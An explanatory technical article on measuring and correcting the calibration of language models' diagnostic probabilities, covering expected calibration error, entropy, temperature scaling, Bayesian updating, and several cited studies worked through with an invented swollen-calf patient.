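# Calibrating a language model's diagnostic probabilities with temperature scaling and Bayesian updating

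## Diagnostic probabilities, calibration, entropy and Bayes' rule

A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. Doctors form one early in a consultation and revise it as answers and test results come in. Given a description of the patient, a large language model can also list a few candidate diseases and, on request, give a probability for each. In a consultation with several turns, where a turn is one question to the patient and the answer, the model can produce a new list after each turn.

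The probabilities on such lists often overstate the chance that the leading diagnosis is right, and they may hardly change when new evidence arrives. Temperature scaling can reduce the overconfidence by flattening the probability distribution, and Bayesian updating can make the probabilities respond to evidence by combining each new finding with the probabilities based on earlier findings. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that asks follow-up questions and applies both methods after each answer.

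Most of the arithmetic uses an invented patient, a woman who comes to a clinic with a swollen, painful calf. The model assigns probabilities of 0.80 to deep vein thrombosis (DVT, a clot in a deep vein of the leg), 0.15 to cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection) and 0.05 to a ruptured Baker's cyst (a burst sac of fluid behind the knee).

### Calibration and how to measure it

Nobody can tell from this one patient whether 0.80 was a good number. She has a clot or she does not. The number becomes testable only over many patients: of all the diagnoses to which the model gives 80%, about 80% should turn out correct. Agreement of this kind between stated probability and observed frequency is calibration. In symbols, for every probability p,

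P(diagnosis correct | stated probability = p) = p

The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it from the leading prediction only. They sort cases into bins by the confidence of that prediction, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

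ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients. For 60 of them, its leading diagnosis has a confidence of 0.90, and 42 of those diagnoses (70%) are right. For the other 40, the confidence is 0.60 and 22 (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The ECE depends on where the bin edges fall, which is a bigger problem for language models because they tend to state the same few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that most of the confidences it collected were one of two or three values, such as 95 and 100. For one model on one test of general knowledge, going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. Small differences in ECE between two systems therefore deserve little weight.

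A useless forecast can also have a low ECE. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a classifier that assigns everyone the overall frequency of the outcome. If 19% of patients with a suspected leg clot have one, a program that gives each of them a 19% probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor identify which patients have a clot.

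The opposite failure, in which a forecast ranks patients well but gives them the wrong probabilities, matters more for diagnosis. It can happen because changing the probabilities doesn't affect the ranking as long as the larger ones stay larger. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of statistical model to the same 6,087 patients with suspected DVT, using the same six facts about each. They measured ranking with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a clot receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without one. All five models had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, but their probabilities differed. Over parts of the range, the random forest overestimated risk and the support vector machine underestimated it, while plain logistic regression and the neural network stayed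 close to the observed frequencies.

For one patient in that study, the five models estimated the probability of a clot as 0.00, 0.011, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.10. The threshold for action was 0.02, so whether the patient crossed it depended on the choice of model. Three of the estimates, two below the threshold and one above it, came from models with the same AUC of 0.84. The team tested the models on the patients used to fit them, so the results are weak evidence of performance on new patients, but they still show that models can rank patients equally well and give the same patient different probabilities.

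*Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports an average calibration slope of 0.41 for models of respiratory infection covering 18 pathogens. The slope comes from regressing the actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted probabilities, log(p / (1 − p)). A slope of 1 is ideal, and 0.41 means that the models exaggerated the differences between patients by more than a factor of two on the log-odds scale. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome coded as 1 or 0, was 0.0838. Predicting each pathogen's overall frequency for every patient would have scored 0.0847. The models could rank patients, but their probabilities were barely more accurate than the base rates.

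### Entropy

Calibration needs many patients and known outcomes. Entropy needs only the list in front of the doctor. It measures, in bits, how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is zero when one disease has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, when the three diseases are equally likely. For the patient with the swollen calf, the three terms are 0.26, 0.41 and 0.22, which add up to 0.88 bits (the terms are rounded). An answer that removes doubt should lower the entropy, so several diagnostic systems choose questions by their expected reduction in entropy. Entropy is static if it hardly changes from turn to turn despite new evidence.

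Entropy doesn't measure whether a diagnosis is correct. If cellulitis had the 0.80 and DVT the 0.15, the entropy would still be 0.88 bits. Falling entropy means that probability is concentrating on fewer diagnoses, which may be the wrong ones.

### Temperature scaling

A neural classifier computes a raw score for each option before it computes a probability. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling inserts one extra step, dividing every score z by the same positive number T:

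pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. Raising T above 1 brings them closer together, and they approach equality as T grows without limit. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely option.

A language model that writes "80%" in its answer supplies no raw scores for diseases, only the stated probabilities. That is enough. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the logarithm of a probability can stand in for the score: the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every option, and the constant cancels in the division. Since exp((log p) / T) equals p^(1/T), temperature scaling of stated probabilities comes down to raising each one to the power 1/T and renormalising:

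pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 2, this means taking the square root of each probability. The square roots of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 are 0.894, 0.387 and 0.224, which add up to 1.505. Dividing each root by that total gives 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15.

| T | DVT | Cellulitis | Ruptured cyst | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 (as stated) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
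| 2 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.55 |

DVT leads in every row because raising two positive numbers to the same positive power, then dividing both by the same total, keeps the larger one larger. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change which diagnosis comes first, so it does not change accuracy. If the patient in fact has cellulitis, the scaled list is still wrong, though it gives DVT a lower probability. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that entropy never falls as T rises, and that the scaled distribution is the closest to the original among distributions with the same entropy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are).

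Temperature scaling preserves the order of diagnoses within one patient's list, but it can change which of two patients has the higher top probability. Suppose one patient's probabilities are (0.60, 0.40, 0) and another's are (0.62, 0.19, 0.19). The second patient's top probability is higher, but at T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.47, so the first patient's is higher. This matters for any system that stops asking questions, or refers a patient to a doctor, when the top probability crosses a fixed threshold.

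Temperature scaling as machine learning now uses it goes back to Guo and colleagues, who choose the T that minimises the log loss on held-out cases, which are labelled cases not used to train the model. The log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the true answer). Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea further back, to a 1958 statistics paper by David Cox, who used the same single parameter to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

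Log loss is very large when a model assigns a low probability to the true diagnosis, so fitting raises T for an overconfident model. Suppose 100 held-out patients all received the list (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and 60 turned out to have DVT, 25 cellulitis and 15 a ruptured cyst. With natural logarithms, the loss under the stated probabilities is 0.22 for each DVT, 1.90 for each cellulitis and 3.00 for each cyst, or 1.06 on average. Rescaling with T = 2 increases the loss for each DVT to 0.52 but reduces the others to 1.36 and 1.91, which lowers the average to 0.94. Fitting would give a T close to 2. If the outcomes had instead been 80, 15 and 5, the stated probabilities would have had the lower average loss (0.61 against 0.72), and T would have stayed at 1.

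Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting a single number, the temperature T. They assume, though, that the held-out cases and future cases come from the same population, and a hospital that uses a T fitted elsewhere cannot be sure of this. With a very small sample, the model may also happen to be right on every held-out case. The log loss then keeps falling as T goes to zero, so fitting T makes the model more overconfident than before. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding values of T below 1 as a simple guard against this.

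Fitted temperatures in diagnosis can be large. In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build a Bayesian network, a graph that links diseases to risk factors and symptoms with a probability on each link. The network's probabilities were badly overconfident. The best T on training cases was 4.99 for DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records, and 6.85 for hospital notes on lung disease. On separate test cases, scaling with these temperatures lowered the Brier score for the top diagnosis from 0.39 to 0.22 for DDXPlus and from 0.44 to 0.18 for the hospital notes.

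Those are big improvements, but they came mostly from reducing overconfidence. The network's first choice was correct in 38% of the DDXPlus test cases and 27% of the lung cases. A forecaster who assigned those percentages to every first choice would score 0.24 and 0.20 (p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion correct), only slightly worse than the scaled network. After scaling, the probabilities were much closer to the actual accuracy on average, but they were still poor at distinguishing correct first choices from incorrect ones.

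Temperature scaling also cannot correct every kind of miscalibration, because it has only one parameter. The respiratory models had a calibration slope of 0.41, which corresponds to a T of about 2.4. But their probabilities were also consistently too high, and dividing log-odds by a constant moves probabilities towards 50% rather than lowering them all.

Wong and colleagues did not fit T to outcomes in this way; MedClarify uses a fixed value of 1.1.

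Sampling temperature has the same name and formula as the temperature in temperature scaling, but it is a different setting and not a calibration method. It acts on the probabilities of the next word fragment while a model writes, and users adjust it by hand to make the text more or less random. It can also change the diagnosis itself. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* (Jarrett, Hill and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of correct leading diagnoses on four emergency cases fell from 100% to 89.4% when GPT-4o's sampling temperature was raised from 0 to 1.

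### Bayes' rule

Temperature scaling reshapes a list without any new information about the patient. Bayes' rule is the standard way to bring new information in. For a disease d and a piece of evidence e,

P(d | e) = P(e | d) × P(d) / Σₖ P(e | k) × P(k)

where k runs over all the candidate diseases. P(d) is the prior, the belief before the evidence. P(e | d) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence in someone who has the disease. P(d | e) is the posterior, the belief afterwards. The sum at the bottom only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

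The DVT study contains the counts for a real update. Of the 6,087 patients, 1,146 had a clot, so the prior is 19%. The finding is a positive D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolved clot. It was positive in 1,047 of the patients with DVT (91%) and in 1,926 of the 4,941 without (39%). Bayes' rule gives

P(DVT | positive) = 0.914 × 0.188 / (0.914 × 0.188 + 0.390 × 0.812) = 0.35

The counts confirm this, since 1,047 of the 2,973 patients with a positive test had a clot. Although the test catches 91% of clots, a positive result raises the probability only from 19% to 35%, because so many people without a clot also test positive. A negative result is stronger evidence here, lowering the probability from 19% to 3% (99 of the 3,114 patients with a negative test had a clot).

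If the prior probability of a disease is low, it can remain low even after a positive result from an excellent test. In an example from *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and 999 of the 99,900 who are not, so someone with a positive result has a 9% chance of having the disease.

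Working in odds turns the rule into a multiplication. The odds of DVT before the test are 1,146 to 4,941, or 0.23. The likelihood ratio, how much more often the finding occurs with the disease than without it, is 0.914 / 0.390 = 2.34. Their product is 0.54, and odds of 0.54 are a probability of 35%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

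In log-odds form, each finding adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Hall and Round (1990) give an example in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*. One patient in five has a pulmonary infarct (lung tissue that has died because a clot blocked its blood supply), and pain on breathing is 16 times as common in these patients as in the rest. In base-2 logarithms, the prior odds of 1:4 are −2 and the pain adds 4, giving 2, or odds of 4:1 (80%). A positive lung scan with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds another 2, raising the odds to 16:1 (94%).

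Adding up findings like this assumes that each one provides new information. Hall and Round warn that two tests may measure the same thing. In the extreme case, the same patients test positive on both, so the second test adds no information, but the calculated odds still rise again. Hall and Round suggest shrinking the total to compensate. A tempered update does this by raising the evidence to a power below 1 to give it less weight.

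With three candidates instead of a yes-or-no question, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and renormalises. Suppose the patient with the swollen calf reports a fever, which occurs in 10% of patients with DVT, 50% with cellulitis and 5% with a ruptured cyst (invented figures, like those in her list). The products are 0.080, 0.075 and 0.0025, and dividing by their sum gives 0.51, 0.48 and 0.02. Unlike temperature scaling, an update can reorder the list, and here one answer has brought cellulitis almost level with DVT.

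### Two meanings of "historical diagnoses"

The prior in that last update was the model's own ranked list of diagnoses from the previous turn. Wong and colleagues write that MedClarify incorporates "historical diagnoses", by which they mean the differential diagnoses from earlier turns of the same consultation, not other patients' diagnoses.

A reader from medicine or statistics could easily take the phrase to mean how often each disease occurred in a set of earlier patients, and how often each finding occurred among those who had the disease. The 19% and the 91% in the DVT example are frequencies of this sort. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build CaRDI, the diagnostic system in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, on such frequencies. They estimate both the disease priors and the likelihoods of patients' answers from counts of training cases. They apply standard smoothing to the counts so that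 a combination missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

The choice of prior can change which diagnosis is most probable. Suppose the clinic's records show that of its last 100 patients with a swollen calf, 20 had DVT, 50 cellulitis and 30 a ruptured cyst. The table shows each prior updated for fever, using the same likelihoods.

| Prior | DVT | Cellulitis | Ruptured cyst |
|---|---|---|---|
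| Earlier ranking | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| after the fever | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Past-patient frequencies | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| after the fever | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Either prior can be wrong. The earlier ranking may reflect details of this patient's story that the clinic's counts leave out, but it also includes any overconfidence in the model's original probabilities. The counts come from observed cases, but those patients may differ from this one.

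Like MedClarify, CaRDI carries beliefs forward, since under Bayes' rule the posterior after one answer serves as the prior for the next. But MedClarify gets its numbers from a language model's judgment of the case at hand, while CaRDI gets them largely from counts of other patients' cases.

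## How far raw model probabilities are from observed accuracy: two measurements

A program could get the 0.80 for DVT in the examples so far from a language model in four ways. It can read the probability the model assigns to the words "deep vein thrombosis". It can prompt the model with the question of whether the patient has DVT and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". It can prompt the model for a percentage, or repeat the same question many times and count how often the answer is DVT. These methods can give different numbers for the same patient, and each has its own sources of error.

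### The probability of a disease name

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a disease name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To get a differential diagnosis, a program scores every candidate name this way, then divides each score by their total so that they sum to 1.

The probability a model gives a diagnosis depends on the wording as well as the disease. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that different wordings of one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. Suppose a model would name the cause of a swollen calf as "cellulitis" with a probability of 0.35, "deep vein thrombosis" with 0.28, "DVT" with 0.15 and "blood clot" with 0.07. A clot has 0.50 in total, but a program that scores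 only the full names puts cellulitis first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the top answer if all the unlisted wordings together have less probability than the gap between the top two candidates. Here the two unlisted wordings have 0.22, which is more than the gap of 0.07.

Long names are also at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The usual correction averages the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this introduces a new distortion, because the tokens after the first are often nearly certain and raise the average. If the 0.28 for "deep vein thrombosis" (DVT) is 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.98 and "cellulitis" is a single token, adding the log-probabilities puts cellulitis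 ahead by 56% to 44%, but averaging them puts DVT ahead by 65% to 35%.

Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, measured the effect of averaging the logarithms instead of adding them. Their models sorted sentences from medical abstracts into five categories, such as "methods" and "results", whose names are three to five tokens long. With added logarithms, BioMistral had an average ECE of about 0.10 and Mistral-7B-Instruct had 0.24. With averaged logarithms, the figures were 0.29 and 0.10. Changing the scoring rule therefore reversed which model looked better calibrated, while accuracy moved by at most 1.4 percentage points.

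This may be because averaging divides each log-probability by the label's number of tokens, which is like using a temperature of 3 to 5 that varies from label to label. That much flattening helps an overconfident model but makes a nearly calibrated one underconfident. Rasmussen and Qin fitted a temperature only to the summed scores, so we don't know whether the two models would still differ if each scoring rule had its own fitted temperature.

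Wording affects diagnosis as well as sentence sorting. Wu, Wang and Rus (2025), in *MIMIC-SR-ICD11*, ranked disease names for patients' accounts of their symptoms, which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten from hospital notes. They scored each name by its average log-probability given the account, minus its average log-probability without the account. They varied the size of this subtraction on two models. In both, subtracting the full amount roughly doubled the share of cases with the right disease near the top, compared with no subtraction. Evidently, much of the raw score reflected how readily the model produces a name for any patient.

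However, the corrected score is no longer a probability of disease. Bayes' rule gives P(d | e) / P(d) = P(e | d) / P(e), so the subtraction keeps the evidence for a disease from the patient's account and removes the prior, including any sound information in the model about how common the disease is.

### "True" against "false"

Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DDO*, describe a consultation system that doesn't score names at all. For each candidate disease, the prompt gives the patient's symptoms and the frequency of each symptom in earlier diagnosed cases. It then asks whether the disease can be diagnosed, with "True" and "False" as the only permitted answers. If z_T and z_F are the model's raw scores for the two words, the confidence in disease i is

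confᵢ = exp(z_T / τ) / (exp(z_T / τ) + exp(z_F / τ))

This is the softmax from the previous section with two options and τ in place of T. The confidence depends only on τ and the difference between the scores. If "True" scores 2 points higher than "False", the confidence is 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.73 at τ = 2.

The model now scores every disease using the same two words, so the length of a disease's name and its number of synonyms have little effect. But it scores each disease separately, so the confidences need not add up to 1. At τ = 1, score differences of 2, 1 and −2 for the three causes of a swollen calf would give confidences of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12, which total 1.73. Turning these into a probability distribution requires a further normalising step.

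Jia and colleagues describe τ as a control on sharpness and list no value for it among their settings. They use "calibration" to mean a different step, training a small add-on to the model that moves the confidence of the correct disease towards 1 and the others towards 0. They judge the result by accuracy. Without the add-on, the disease with the highest true-or-false confidence was correct in 86.5%, 78.7% and 54.2% of cases on three sets of Chinese consultation records. The disease with the highest written number was correct in 78.8%, 74.5% and 39.4%. The first test set has 103 patients, so the difference there is about eight people.

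Those results are evidence that the true-or-false readout ranks diseases better, but they don't show whether diagnoses given a confidence of 0.88 are correct 88% of the time. The value of τ could not have affected these results, since it doesn't change the order of the diseases.

### Written numbers and repeated samples

Any model can write its confidence as a percentage, even if its provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. These percentages cluster on a few round values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; also circulated as *Rescaling confidence*) tested six models and found that the most common values overstate accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95 and was right on 85% of those questions. The percentages were still informative, since a correct answer had a higher written confidence than an incorrect one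 with a probability of 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the model.

Temperature scaling cannot change a probability that the model writes as 100%. One raised to any power is one, and zero raised to any positive power is zero, so the list (1, 0, 0) stays the same at every T. A system has to replace the 100% with something slightly lower first, and the choice of replacement affects the result. With two candidates and T = 2, replacing 100% with 99% gives a scaled probability of 91%, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 97%.

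In medicine, the probabilities a language model writes can be far too high before any test is done. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, an early comparison using GPT-4, includes a pneumonia case with a reference probability of 25% to 42%. The model's median estimate over 100 runs was 72%, and the median among 553 clinicians was 80%.

Repeated sampling measures a model's confidence by how often it gives the same answer, instead of asking it to state a number. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same question many times at a sampling temperature of 1. A second model reduced each answer to a short standard form, and the share of the most common answer served as the confidence. Different wordings of the same answer count together, so if 14 of 20 samples name a clot,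 the confidence is 70% however they phrase it. But the share depends on the sampling temperature. Close to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the share approaches 100% whether that answer is right or wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The shares were reliably close to accuracy only when base models, which are trained just to predict text, answered in a word or a sentence. Models with further training were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

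The proposed explanation is that calibration depends on what a model can predict before it starts to write. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60%, shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely would lower its training loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. But the shift has to begin with the first token, so the model must already be able to predict how likely it is to reach each answer, which is often impossible before a long chain of reasoning.

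### How post-training sharpens confidence

Base models learn by minimising log loss on existing text, which favours accurate probabilities. Suppose the text in cases like the swollen calf goes on to name DVT 60% of the time and cellulitis 40%. If the model gives DVT probability p and cellulitis 1 − p, its average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and produce preferred answers. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward in the same cases is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. So a small advantage for DVT is enough to push the model towards naming it every time. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the general form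 of this argument.

There is good evidence that post-training worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Post-training raised both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in all six. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 0.04 to 0.24 for the smaller Qwen3 and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smaller Gemma 3. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked the sharpening of the probabilities in a model with 2.8 billion parameters and found that the entropy of the first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

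The experiment by Xie and colleagues is better evidence that ordinary next-token training can restore calibration than that reinforcement learning destroys it. They started with a Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.163. More reinforcement learning lowered the ECE to 0.135, while a related method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers lowered it to 0.117. Xie and colleagues credit these small improvements to higher accuracy. Ordinary next-token training on the same material lowered the ECE to 0.034.

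Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another source of overconfidence in conversation. Models gave the same answer higher confidence when the transcript presented it as their own rather than the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points with a true-or-false readout, 18 with written percentages and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". A diagnostic system that has a model rate its own earlier diagnosis is exposed to this bias.

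Researchers disagree about which readout is best calibrated. Rasmussen and Qin cite work from 2023 in which written confidences were usually better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that written percentages had a higher ECE than token probabilities in all six post-trained models they tested. Their test was hard for written percentages because models had to rate each of the four options separately, so a model that rates any answer highly would be wrong about three of them.

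### Hospital records: Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B

Gao, Myers and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons in diagnosis in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper. The full results followed in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025). The data came from 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%.

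Gao and colleagues turned each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments into a written description and gave it to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat. They obtained probabilities in three ways. First, they asked whether the patient had the disease, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as options, and applied a softmax to the scores of the two answers. Second, they asked how likely the disease was and used the percentage the model wrote. Third, they trained XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, to predict patients' outcomes from the model's internal numerical representation of the description. The benchmark was XGBoost trained directly on the hospital data. The table gives the ECE of each method.

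| Method | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no probability, Mistral | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Yes-or-no probability, Llama | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Written percentage, Mistral | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Written percentage, Llama | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost on Mistral's representation | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| XGBoost on Llama's representation | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
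| XGBoost on the hospital data | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

For sepsis, the yes-or-no probabilities have the lowest ECE in the table, but they were useless. They always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition, and their average AUC across the tests was 0.499, no better than chance. The average for written percentages was 0.509. When probabilities are nearly constant, ECE mostly measures how far they are from the frequency of the disease. A fixed 0.33 is 0.10 from the frequency of sepsis, 0.17 from that of arrhythmia and 0.22 from that of heart failure, close to the pattern in the first row.

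The written percentages were also unstable. When the description included the patient's sex, Llama's ECE for heart failure dropped from 0.77 to 0.01. Adding one word about a patient should not change a sound risk estimate that much, so even the low ECE is not good evidence that the percentages are reliable.

The models' internal representations contained information about the patients. For sepsis, XGBoost ranked patients almost as well from a model's internal representation as from the hospital data. Comparing XGBoost with the direct readouts favours XGBoost, because it learned from the outcomes of several hundred of these patients, while the direct readouts had no examples.

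Both language models are now old, and Mistral-7B was small even for its time, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They also don't show that token probabilities are unreliable in general. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found them a promising predictor of whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct, though that is a different task from estimating a patient's risk from a page of laboratory values.

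### MedEVM: evidence that arrives turn by turn

A more recent study, *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), measures a model's probabilities over the course of a case. Its benchmark, MedEVM, uses 1,050 published case reports. Each case has ten candidate diagnoses: the confirmed one and nine plausible alternatives that GPT-5.4 proposed. The report is split into small pieces of evidence, about 26 per case, and the model receives one per turn without having to ask for it. After each piece, the model either waits or submits a diagnosis, which ends the case.

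Feng and colleagues also marked the earliest turn at which the evidence singles out the correct diagnosis. A case stayed in the benchmark only if three other models agreed on the exact turn. On average, the evidence was sufficient by turn 21. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 items and rated 94% of them accurate by majority vote.

At each turn, the probability probe adds the start of a formatted reply to a copy of the conversation, stopping where the diagnosis letter belongs. It then reads the probabilities of the letters A to J at that position and divides each by their sum. If C has a probability of 0.24 and the ten letters together have 0.60, diagnosis C gets 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40. The probe also works on turns when the model waited, and it doesn't influence what the model does next because nothing is added to the real conversation.

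Scoring letters avoids the effects of disease-name length and competition between synonyms, but the labels still have some effect. When Feng and colleagues reassigned the letters but kept the diagnoses in the same order, 9.7% to 28.8% of final outcomes changed, depending on the model.

Seven models each ran with reasoning mode off and on. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before its reply, and the probe reads the letters after those steps. "Early" in the table is the percentage of cases in which the model submitted a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy covers only submitted diagnoses. All figures are percentages, with reasoning off first and on second.

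| Model | Early | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 → 99.7 | 10.9 → 11.3 | 65.4 → 89.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 → 99.7 | 30.5 → 12.0 | 78.0 → 90.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 → 99.6 | 59.2 → 13.9 | 55.0 → 87.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 → 99.6 | 55.4 → 17.3 | 66.9 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0 → 94.9 | 70.2 → 37.8 | 36.3 → 76.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 → 94.1 | 72.9 → 36.8 | 31.3 → 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 → 97.3 | 70.5 → 28.5 | 36.8 → 39.7 |

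Even the best ECE here, 31.3%, is very large. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B's ECE rose to 74.4%. The average gap between its two most probable letters was 100 percentage points after rounding, so the leading letter had almost all the probability nearly every time. When confidence is always close to 100%, the ECE is roughly the error rate, so the leading diagnosis was right on only about 26% of the measured turns.

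A likely reason for such extreme probabilities is that the model has usually settled on a diagnosis in its reasoning before the probe reads the letter probabilities. The reply is then nearly certain to match that diagnosis, so the probability of "C" mostly reflects the match and is little evidence of whether the diagnosis is correct. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fits this explanation less well. With reasoning on, its average gap between the top two letters was only 36 points, and its ECE barely rose, from 36.8% to 39.7%. Its accuracy still fell from 70.5% to 28.5%, so diagnosis can get much worse while ECE stays about the same.

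Some of the rise in ECE with reasoning on may come from a change in the mix of turns measured and not from higher confidence at a given turn. The ECE pools every turn at which the probe took a reading, and a case yields no more readings once the model submits. With reasoning on, almost every case ended early, and only 3 to 51 of the 1,050 cases, depending on the model, reached the turn with sufficient evidence. The readings therefore come mostly from turns with little evidence, when any model would be wrong more often.

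Many of the wrong diagnoses came from answering too soon. In a separate test on nine models with reasoning off, Feng and colleagues blocked every submission made before the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points among the cases this affected.

The figures don't transfer directly to a clinic. Published case reports favour unusual diseases. Feng and colleagues also removed questions that models could answer from superficial cues, which lowers accuracy and makes a confident model look worse. The table includes no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

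### What one temperature could repair

A single temperature works best when a model is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere. If the leading letter in a MedEVM case has 99.91% and the other nine have 0.01% each, T = 8 lowers the leading letter to 26%, about the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on. One fitted temperature could therefore remove most of a 74-point gap between probability and accuracy. A case that started at 99%, with the rest shared equally, would end at 21%, so some difference between cases remains. That difference helps a doctor only if the model is also right more often in the cases with higher probabilities, which the ECE doesn't measure.

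Scaling keeps the order of the diagnoses, so Qwen3.8-27B's submitted diagnoses would still be 36.8% accurate if it submitted them at the same turns. Scaling could help indirectly if a system kept asking questions because of the lower probability.

A single temperature also cannot correct errors that differ by disease. In the hospital records, the yes-or-no probability was about 0.33 for every patient. Raising it to the 43% frequency of sepsis would take a T of about 2.5, while lowering it to the 11% frequency of heart failure would take a T of about 0.34. Any single T other than 1 therefore makes at least one of the two estimates worse. Even with a separate temperature for each disease, every patient would receive roughly the disease's overall frequency, and the AUC would stay at about 0.5.

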